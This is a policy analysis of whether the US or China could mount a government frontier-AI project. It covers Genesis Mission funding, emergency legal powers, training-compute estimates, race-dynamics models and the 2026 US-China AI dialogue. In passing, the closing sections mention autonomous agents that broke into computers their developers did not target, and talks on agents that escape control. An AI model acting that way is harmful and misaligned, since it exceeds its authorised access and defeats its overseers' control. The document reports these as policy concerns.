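The US government already has one AI project that it compares to the Manhattan Project. Trump launched the Genesis Mission under the Energy Department on 24 November 2025 with the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). The order calls for a platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data, and for AI models that specialise in particular sciences. The department wants to double the productivity of American research within ten years. The order does not call for a general-purpose frontier model.

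Funding for the Genesis Mission is modest by the standard of the Manhattan Project. Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work in fiscal 2027, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Other federal agencies have together pledged more than $5 billion, though this may include research they would have funded anyway. Companies have promised $2.5 billion, partly as computing time and access to models. Darío Gil, who runs Genesis, denies reports that his office is diverting research money to it, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

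The largest recent awards went to scientific research. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* reports that in October the Department of Energy gave $159 million to 12 projects on subjects such as fusion, rare-earth metals and particle accelerators.

Genesis also has a military side. The Pentagon expected to commit over $200 million to Genesis in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in 2027, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission*. One of the mission's 33 research challenges is to design weapons components faster with AI agents. Brandon Williams, head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, wrote in War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* that the agency, which maintains American nuclear warheads, plans to use Genesis to improve their designs. If the government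 wanted its own frontier model, Genesis's most useful contributions would be secure computers and working agreements with the companies.

### Emergency powers

The main American emergency law is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Under it, the president can make companies fill government orders before anyone else's, and can control how materials, services and facilities are distributed. The government has used priority orders often, but the power over distribution has been largely untested since the Korean War, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The act also lets the government make loans, commit to purchases, and keep a volunteer reserve of executives to call on.

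The Defense Production Act does not let the president seize a company. The original act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in the 1950s. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. A full takeover of the AI laboratories would therefore probably need a new law or the owners' consent.

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in February 2026. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that whether he could have forced the company to comply depends on what he demanded. An order for more of a product a company already sells is an ordinary use of the act, whereas an order to train a different model would be much easier to challenge. According to Lawfare, the administration apparently dropped the threat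 within days and chose to exclude Anthropic instead, so no court has settled the question.

Congress also has to renew the act regularly. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, it lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, which included the Gulf War, and again in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot sign new contracts with priority ratings, as Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains. Most of the act was due to expire again on 30 September 2026, but Congress presumably extended it, because the administration invoked it that October to pay for more fuel production.

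China's government has wider powers. Once the state has ordered mobilisation, the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 allows officials to requisition civilian equipment and facilities, with compensation, and to require most working-age adults to perform support duties. Even without mobilisation, the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges companies and citizens to assist intelligence work. Beijing is not known to have used the mobilisation law on an AI company. It may rarely need to, because companies that depend on official goodwill, subsidies and licences have good reason to comply with informal requests.

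### From a decision to a trained model

The delays below are rough estimates for the United States. They assume strong political support, and some of the steps would overlap.

| Step | Using the companies' resources | Building a separate project |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Days for a priority order, months or more if a company sues | Weeks |
| Money | Two weeks to three months | The same in an emergency, a year or more otherwise |
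| Chips | Weeks | One to two years |
| Power | Already connected | One to five years |
| Security | Six months to a year | Six months to a year |
| Staff | One to six months | A year or more |
| Trial runs and training | Six months to a year | Six months to a year |

Congress can act quickly when it is frightened. In March 2020 it approved about $2.2 trillion of pandemic relief two weeks after the president declared a national emergency. It normally moves much more slowly. By late October 2026 the House had passed only three of the 12 spending bills for a fiscal year that had already begun, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026).

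State-owned computers take years even with willing suppliers. Bennet (2026) reports in *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* that the Energy Department announced two supercomputers for Los Alamos in October 2025 and expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028. Private companies can be faster. Berg and Ho note that xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months, when even 16 months would usually have been impressively fast. Power plants of more than three gigawatts, however, have historically taken about five years to build.

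Top-secret clearances often take more than six months, and many researchers are not citizens. The government could let researchers start on unclassified work while they wait, at some risk of leaks. Training a model is unlikely to take less than a couple of months. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* assumes that large training runs last two to nine months. Engineers would also need time for smaller trials beforehand.

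These delays suggest that a project would take 12 to 18 months if it used the companies' resources and about three years if it were separate. A separate project would most likely be held up by a shortage of chips. A priority order has no legal force over the Taiwanese factories that make most advanced chips, and it puts the government's orders first without adding any factory capacity. The October fuel plan has the same weakness. In CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*, an energy adviser said there was "no slack in U.S. refining". A project that took over existing data centres would have its chips almost at once, and would be more likely to wait for cleared staff and secure systems.

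### How large a training run could the United States reach?

In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated in two ways that a national project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That is 500 times as large as Grok 3's training run and about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's.

Their first method starts with money. They assumed that the government would spend $244 billion a year for three years, with 80 per cent going on hardware, and that a dollar would buy 30 per cent more computing power each year. The chips would run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), with the same adjustments for efficiency (0.4) and lower-precision arithmetic (2) as in the Grok 3 estimate:

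0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹

The other method pools the AI hardware already in the country. Berg and Ho valued this hardware in the United States at $99 billion and expected companies to add about $230 billion a year, which would together provide the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips. They estimated that a run on these chips would use 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Using an H100's usual speed and the same assumptions about efficiency, the total is about 1.8 × 10²⁹, so their headline figure is safer.

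The annual budget in the first method matches NASA's peak share of GDP in the Apollo years. The Manhattan Project's peak share was half as large, so a project on that scale would reach only about 6 × 10²⁸ operations, or 150 times the number used to train Grok 3.

Berg and Ho's estimate that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity may be too low. Twenty-seven million actual H100s would draw about 38 gigawatts, including cooling. Berg and Ho reach their lower figure partly by assuming that newer chips will be more efficient, which is reasonable. But they also seem to have counted only 40 per cent of the power because the chips would reach only 40 per cent of their top speed. Chips in training usually draw much more than 40 per cent of their full power. Without this reduction, the project would need up to 18.5 gigawatts, about twice the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity that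 Berg and Ho thought could supply it, and might have to spread its training over several sites.

When Berg and Ho wrote, buying chips and pooling them gave similar results, but newer spending figures suggest that pooling would now allow a much larger training run. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. If half of that goes on AI hardware, these four companies alone are buying about 60 per cent more than Berg and Ho expected the whole country to buy. A government that spent the Apollo programme's share of GDP would spend only a little more than a third of the four companies' total investment.

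The end of 2027 is less realistic than it was, because a project that started now would have about a year left and would need most of it for clearances and trial runs. The end of 2028 is more plausible, though still ahead of the current trend. The largest data centre's capacity is doubling every seven months, so growth of 500 times takes just over five years, and a company would reach the same size in about mid-2030. Berg and Ho also warn that a sudden rush of orders would raise chip prices, and that a war over Taiwan, one of the most likely reasons to start a project, could cut off the supply.

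### China under chip controls

China could move faster than the United States on legal authority and probably on power, since it adds far more generating capacity each year. Its main problem is chips. If it could pool a fifth as much computing power as Berg and Ho's American project, roughly the ratio in Epoch AI's 2025 count of AI supercomputers, a 100-day training run would reach about 4 × 10²⁸ operations, still 100 times as many as Grok 3's. Over nine months, the same chips could perform about 1.1 × 10²⁹.

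That outline is optimistic. The count missed many private and secret machines, and China's chips are of several incompatible kinds and spread over many sites, so engineers would struggle to use them all for one model. Licensed imports of Nvidia's H200 would help the project, while tighter controls would hinder it. Pooling would also increase the project's computing power only once. After that, the project could grow only as fast as China could make or import more chips, so export controls would limit a second model even more than the first.

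### Would a takeover slow the work down?

Nationalisation could drive away the people the project needed most. Researchers have resigned over much smaller steps, such as supplying the Pentagon with an existing model, and the US government has no ordinary power to make them stay. Supporters of a central project can reply that almost all the scientists at Los Alamos stayed, and that researchers could keep their present employers and salaries if the companies worked as contractors. Contracting would probably keep more of them than a formal takeover, especially if they feared a rival, but it would do less to reassure those who object to military work itself.

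Pooling computers could also disrupt work in progress. Berg and Ho estimate that putting all the country's AI computing under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much as it would otherwise have, and bring progress forward by about a year. The companies use different chips and software, so a difficult merger could easily delay work by as long. Pooling would also take computers away from customers, including the Pentagon's own staff. The government could avoid much of this disruption by taking only newly delivered chips and leaving existing services alone, though the project would then grow more slowly.

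Secrecy also deprives researchers of outsiders' help in finding mistakes, and it may drive away foreign customers. Buntz reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, wrote on LinkedIn that nobody would trust an American AI company partly owned by the US government. Aschenbrenner would reply that a company with weak security could lose far more, because a rival that stole a finished model would get most of its value without paying to train it.

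Williams, the nuclear weapons chief, told a conference that isolated government projects fall behind industry and that procurement cycles of five to seven years were now too slow. According to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, his agency has therefore approved a commercial cloud service from Amazon for some of its nuclear secrets. This compromise lets the government protect its data while still using commercial technology, but it leaves the state dependent on the supplier.

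## How beliefs about a rival's programme can start a race

If the United States could train a far larger model within 12 to 18 months of deciding to, a Chinese planner who waits for proof of that decision may react too late. The planner has to act on a belief about American intentions, just as American planners have to guess at China's. Such beliefs, even false ones, can start a race in which each state speeds up or accepts more risk because it thinks the other may build such a model first.

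American leaders already talk about a race. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We must stay ahead". Neither man said what winning would mean, and neither was necessarily talking about machines far beyond human ability, because "SI" is the government's compulsory term for AI of any kind.

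### Four premises

The claim that states are racing to develop general-purpose AI for their armed forces depends on four premises: a state's rival wants such a system, the rival can get it, being first brings a lasting advantage, and speeding up improves the state's chance of being first.

There is little public evidence that either the United States or China wants to train a frontier model for its armed forces. The Pentagon's strategy concentrates on commercial models, the PLA's tenders are mostly for help with existing tasks, and specialists disagree about whether Beijing is pursuing AGI. People who believe in a race can reply that a government would hide its most important programme, and could change its mind faster than a rival could respond. That argument is a good reason to keep watching, but a poor reason to conclude that the rival has already decided to build such a model, because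 it applies to any technology a rival might want.

A rival that wants AGI in the strict sense may also be unable to build it, since nobody has shown how and China is short of the chips it would need to try. But a state may race because it thinks it can succeed, even if it is wrong. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

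The premise about lasting advantage is the hardest to judge. The United States was the only nuclear power for just four years, and AI models may be easier to copy than bombs. If the developer cited by the House committees is right, a Chinese open-weight model matched some of the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview within about five months. But AI might become good enough at AI research for a short lead to grow by itself, or good enough at cyberattacks for the leader to disable its rival's project. A lasting advantage is less likely if the models only do office work and analysis. A lead of a few months might be decisive with a model that could greatly speed up its own development, but no government can be sure in advance that it is about to have one.

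*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that states may overestimate the gains from racing and that racing makes their opponents more likely to race. Both may then move faster and take more risks without either gaining a lead. Supporters of racing think the situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Their argument works if the rival will race regardless, but if the rival would hold back as long as it felt safe, each state does best by matching the other, and reassurance may work better than speed.

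*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that two states may race despite the danger of a catastrophe that would harm both. Suppose that whichever state first uses the technology has a probability *q* of causing a disaster in which each state loses *D*. A state then faces the same expected loss, *qD*, whether it goes first or lets its rival do so. Because this loss is the same either way, only the advantage of winning over losing affects the choice, and racing is the better option however large *D* is. This simplified version of the argument assumes that the rival will go ahead anyway and is equally careful. If one state's restraint would persuade the other to wait, the size of the disaster matters again.

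### How strong does the belief have to be?

Let *p* be a state's estimate of the probability that its rival is serious, meaning that it will build the system. Let *L* be the loss from coming second and *c* the cost of racing. The state races if

*p* × *L* > *c*

With *L* = 100 and *c* = 20, it races once *p* exceeds 0.2.

Suppose the state starts with *p* = 0.1 and its rival then announces a programme. If 90 per cent of serious states and 60 per cent of unserious ones would announce one, then out of 1,000 possible rivals, 90 of the 100 serious ones and 540 of the 900 unserious ones would do so. Only 90 of those 630 are serious, so *p* rises to about 0.14 and the state does not race.

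Suppose instead that the rival's legislature funds the programme, as would happen in 80 per cent of serious states and 10 per cent of unserious ones. That leaves 80 serious states and 90 unserious ones, so *p* rises to about 0.47, far above the threshold. Funding is much more informative because it is a costly signal.

The table adds two other kinds of evidence. All the percentages are invented, and each row starts from *p* = 0.1.

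| Evidence | Serious states that would show it | Unserious states that would show it | New value of *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials use a compulsory term such as "super intelligence" | 100% | 100% | 0.10 |
| Announcement | 90% | 60% | 0.14 |
| Budget request | 85% | 40% | 0.19 |
| Enacted funding | 80% | 10% | 0.47 |

The example makes assumptions that real governments cannot rely on. It treats the percentages as known, but an intelligence agency would have to guess them from a handful of past cases. It also assumes that a serious rival is sure to win unless the state races, and that racing removes the whole loss. If racing only halved the chance of coming second, the threshold would double to 0.4. If it reduced the chance by a third, the threshold would be 0.6, and even enacted funding would not justify racing. The cost *c* also has to include any added danger of an accident, which is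 easy to leave out of a budget.

Beliefs about the stakes matter as much as beliefs about the rival. If the state sets *L* at 150 instead of 100, the threshold falls to 0.13, and an announcement alone is enough to make the state race. At 250, the threshold is 0.08, and the state races without any new evidence. A president who says that the winner takes everything is in effect arguing for a larger *L*.

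The example also leaves out the rival's reaction, which could turn a mistake into a real race even if neither state initially intends to build the system. One state might set *L* at 150, take the other's announcement seriously and fund a programme as a precaution. The other might then see enacted funding, raise its estimate to 0.47 and fund a programme of its own. That would seem to prove the first state right, although its own precaution caused the programme it feared. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, a newsletter essay, describes the same problem: "What one considers reasonable hedging appears to others as aggression."

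### When there is nothing to see

A state that sees no sign of a rival programme should lower its estimate, but by how much depends on how well the rival could hide one. In the table, 10 per cent of unserious states still fund something that looks like a programme, while the chance that outsiders would notice a serious state's funding varies.

| Starting value of *p* | After seeing nothing, if outsiders notice 80% of serious programmes | After seeing nothing, if they notice 20% |
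|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

The second row matters more, because it describes a state that is already worried enough to race. If it could expect to notice a serious programme, seeing nothing would bring its estimate well below the threshold of 0.2. If the rival could hide most programmes, the estimate would stay above the threshold:

0.25 × 0.8 ÷ (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.9) ≈ 0.23

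Secrecy can also prevent a race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the example of South Africa, which had built six nuclear weapons by 1990. Its rivals did not know how far behind they were, and did not build their own. But after one hidden programme is discovered, any state will find it harder to be reassured by a lack of evidence that a rival has one.

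With general-purpose AI, it is easier to observe how many advanced chips a country has than what it intends to use them for. China's shortage of these chips would hold back even a secret programme, which gives American analysts some reassurance. Chinese analysts lack that reassurance because American companies already have the chips, so they have to rely more on guesses about what Washington intends.

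### Why knowing more about rivals can make a race more dangerous

Better information about a rival's intentions would have helped both states in the example. But in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI, information about rivals' abilities can leave the teams worse off.

Each of *n* teams has a capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and its score is its capability minus *s*. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a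 disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers *s* by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and loss are equal, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Teams take more care when skill matters more, when they dislike each other less and when there are fewer of them.

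If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety level depends only on its lead over the team in second place. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster. A leader that is 1 or more ahead takes every precaution.

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following risks of disaster for two teams:

| Importance of skill (*μ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Teams know nothing | Each team knows its own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
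|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The first two rows show that, surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when both teams' capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own. Teams that know only their own capabilities cut corners only if they are weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both capabilities are public, even a very strong leader cuts corners if its rival is close behind, which happens more often than two weak teams meeting. The result depends on enmity and the importance of skill, and it reverses in the last row, where both are low.

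In the model, adding competitors usually raises the risk. With *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 and teams that know nothing, going from two teams to five raises it from zero to 60 per cent. The model therefore usually predicts more danger if the real competitors are several companies instead of two governments.

The model cannot be used to predict whether a race will start, because every team in it is already competing. The team with the best score also always wins in the model, so luck plays no part.

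### How much difference does a small lead make?

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model. In their version, two states compete for a dangerous military technology, and each state's performance *k* is its capability minus its investment in safety. The probability that state *i* beats state *j* is

e^(*mk*ᵢ) ÷ (e^(*mk*ᵢ) + e^(*mk*ⱼ))

where e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity. The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A state that is 0.5 ahead wins 62 per cent of the time when *m* = 1 and 95 per cent of the time when *m* = 6.

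Disasters usually become more likely as *m* rises, because cutting corners then raises the chance of winning by more. Whether public information helps also depends on *m*. States compete less if they learn they are far apart, but take much bigger risks if they learn they are close. In the main numerical example, where enmity is 0.9, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

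Nobody can measure *m* for general-purpose AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states will believe it is high if they expect rapid, predictable progress. They give the example of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium it would take ranged from 44 tons to a single pound, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast the remaining work much better, and they spent heavily. Governments may treat AI as the same kind of race if they think that more chips reliably produce a better model. They have less reason to sacrifice safety for a small lead if they think the next advance depends on an unpredictable idea.

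The basic version assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. This fits AI badly, because a company or army in second place will still use its own model. When the loser's precautions matter too, each state takes fewer of them, since it alone loses ground by being careful but gets only part of the benefit. If neither state knows its own capability, both states' choices matter equally and enmity is 0.9, safety can fall to 55 per cent of its previous level.

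A large lead does not always make a race safer either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, finds that a lagging state that is only moderately hostile or not very capable will wait until it has caught up before using a dangerous technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the wider result as showing that a large gap lowers risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. An American policy of staying far ahead could therefore make a moderately hostile China more cautious, or push a very hostile one into using unsafe systems.

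### The German bomb, the missile gap and Star Wars

Many physicists went to Los Alamos because they feared a German atomic bomb. That fear began after German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. In 1942, the German army decided that a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time for the war. German scientists continued with a much smaller research effort and never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. Germany surrendered before the United States finished its own bomb. Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt about German research in 1939, later said that if he had known Germany would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb."

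The belief was wrong, but acting on it may still have been reasonable, because a German bomb would have been so terrible that even a small *p* justified a large effort. The fear also affected safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that uncertainty about Germany helps explain why the Americans pressed on despite the physicist Edward Teller's worry that a test might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations had shown that this was very unlikely, but some scientists remained uneasy until the test.

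In the 1950s, Nikita Khrushchev falsely boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping to persuade the Americans that they were too far behind to compete. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. Better information in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had four, while the United States had 40. The bluff had encouraged the Americans to build faster, and by 1965 they had over 1,000 missiles.

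Most of those missiles came after the Americans had learned the truth. By then the programmes had money, contractors and political supporters, and the United States had other reasons to want missiles. A false belief can therefore help to start a build-up that continues after the belief is disproved.

In March 1983, President Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called "Star Wars". Soviet leaders feared that the shield would let the United States strike first and then stop the weakened Soviet retaliation, or that it was a cover for putting weapons in space. The United States spent about $30 billion on the programme over the following decade and never built the shield.

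The Soviet response was more limited than the fear would suggest. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces who studied Soviet documents from the period, found that the Soviet Union avoided a direct technological race and put its effort into advanced missiles and anti-satellite weapons that could defeat a missile shield. In May 1987 it launched a test version of a laser battle station, which failed to reach orbit. Work on the station had begun in the 1970s, so Reagan's speech cannot have started the project.

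A state that fears its rival's system can respond without building the same one. The Soviet Union thought it could overcome an American missile shield with more missiles and decoys, so it expected to lose less by not having a shield of its own. A state worried about a rival's general-purpose AI might instead protect its networks or prepare to attack the rival's data centres. That would be less like a race to build AI, but it might not be safer.

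These cases became famous partly because the fears were exaggerated. But Western states badly underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme, which continued in secret for years after Moscow signed a treaty banning such weapons.

### Who is racing now?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who predicted a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, thinks the competition between states is real. He argues that superintelligence would give the first country to build it an overwhelming military advantage. He wants the United States to have a comfortable lead so that it can slow down for safety at the critical moment. The risk is that China will see the Americans speed up without knowing that they plan to slow down later.

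Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also expect states to compete over superintelligence, but oppose an American Manhattan Project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that a state trying to dominate through AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage its project, with anything from cyberattacks to air strikes on data centres. They hope this threat will deter all sides from trying. But a state cannot threaten a project it does not know about. It might also mistake an ordinary commercial data centre for a military project and attack it, in which case a false belief could start a war instead of a race. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of vastly more capable machines, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

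Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be harmful even if no race existed. It can make governments less willing to co-operate, encourage developers to cut corners and persuade a rival that it must compete. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the evidence for a Chinese race to superintelligence was weak, and that American claims of such a race might start one.

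Strategic Computing partly supports this argument. Fear of Japan helped to win over Congress in 1983, although the officials who used it did not believe Japan was ahead. But talk of an AI race has been common since at least 2017, and neither the United States nor China is publicly known to have started training a frontier model for its armed forces. If such talk does help to cause a race, its effect so far has been slow or has taken a form other than a state development programme.

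The money better fits the explanation that companies are racing each other and governments are joining in as customers. Private companies are investing far more in AI than the Pentagon has requested for it, let alone received, and both countries' armed forces can use models that companies would have trained anyway. A company might also release a model early because it fears another company in the same city, even without a foreign rival.

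One weakness of this explanation is that a government can race through its companies without training anything itself, by declining to regulate them or by obstructing the other side's. Frudd reports that Trump said in November he was open to "reasonable" rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Bessent called keeping American laboratories at the frontier the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

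Blocking a rival's access to chips is not racing in the strict sense, because it slows the rival without speeding anyone up. But a government that tolerates weaker safety rules at home because of China is accepting more risk to stay ahead, and so is a defence department whose strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". On the public evidence, the United States is racing to adopt general-purpose AI and to keep its companies in front. The evidence that either country is racing to develop such AI for its own armed forces is much weaker.

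### The US-China dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start official talks on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Chinese state media and commentators said the Americans had asked for talks because they feared China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026).

The first round of the dialogue took place in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. During the visit, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House said the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The ministry's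 statement at least suggests that Beijing did not think the new term announced a new weapon.

Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the US-China AI dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the governments to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The talks may also cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

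An incident channel could let one government quickly explain an AI accident that the other might otherwise take for a deliberate attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Such an accident is plausible because autonomous agents have already broken into computers that their developers did not intend them to attack. The channel needs clear rules to work, but public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

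The channel would do much less to correct mistaken beliefs about military programmes. Neither government has publicly offered to disclose its military AI budget, let inspectors into data centres or announce large training runs in advance. Agreeing to talk also commits a state to little, so one that was secretly racing would have almost as much reason to accept as one that was not. Acceptance should therefore barely change *p*. But the dialogue is some evidence about enmity, since both governments evidently think that some AI disasters would hurt them both.

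Their understanding on military AI has similar limits. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese account called for AI to remain under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. It is unclear whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has said how it would check the other's compliance. Even if both sides kept to the understanding, it would restrict how they use AI, not how fast they build it.

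The two governments scheduled the next round for 27 November as part of their existing trade talks, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who led the September round, mainly handle economic policy, and neither runs his country's military AI programmes.
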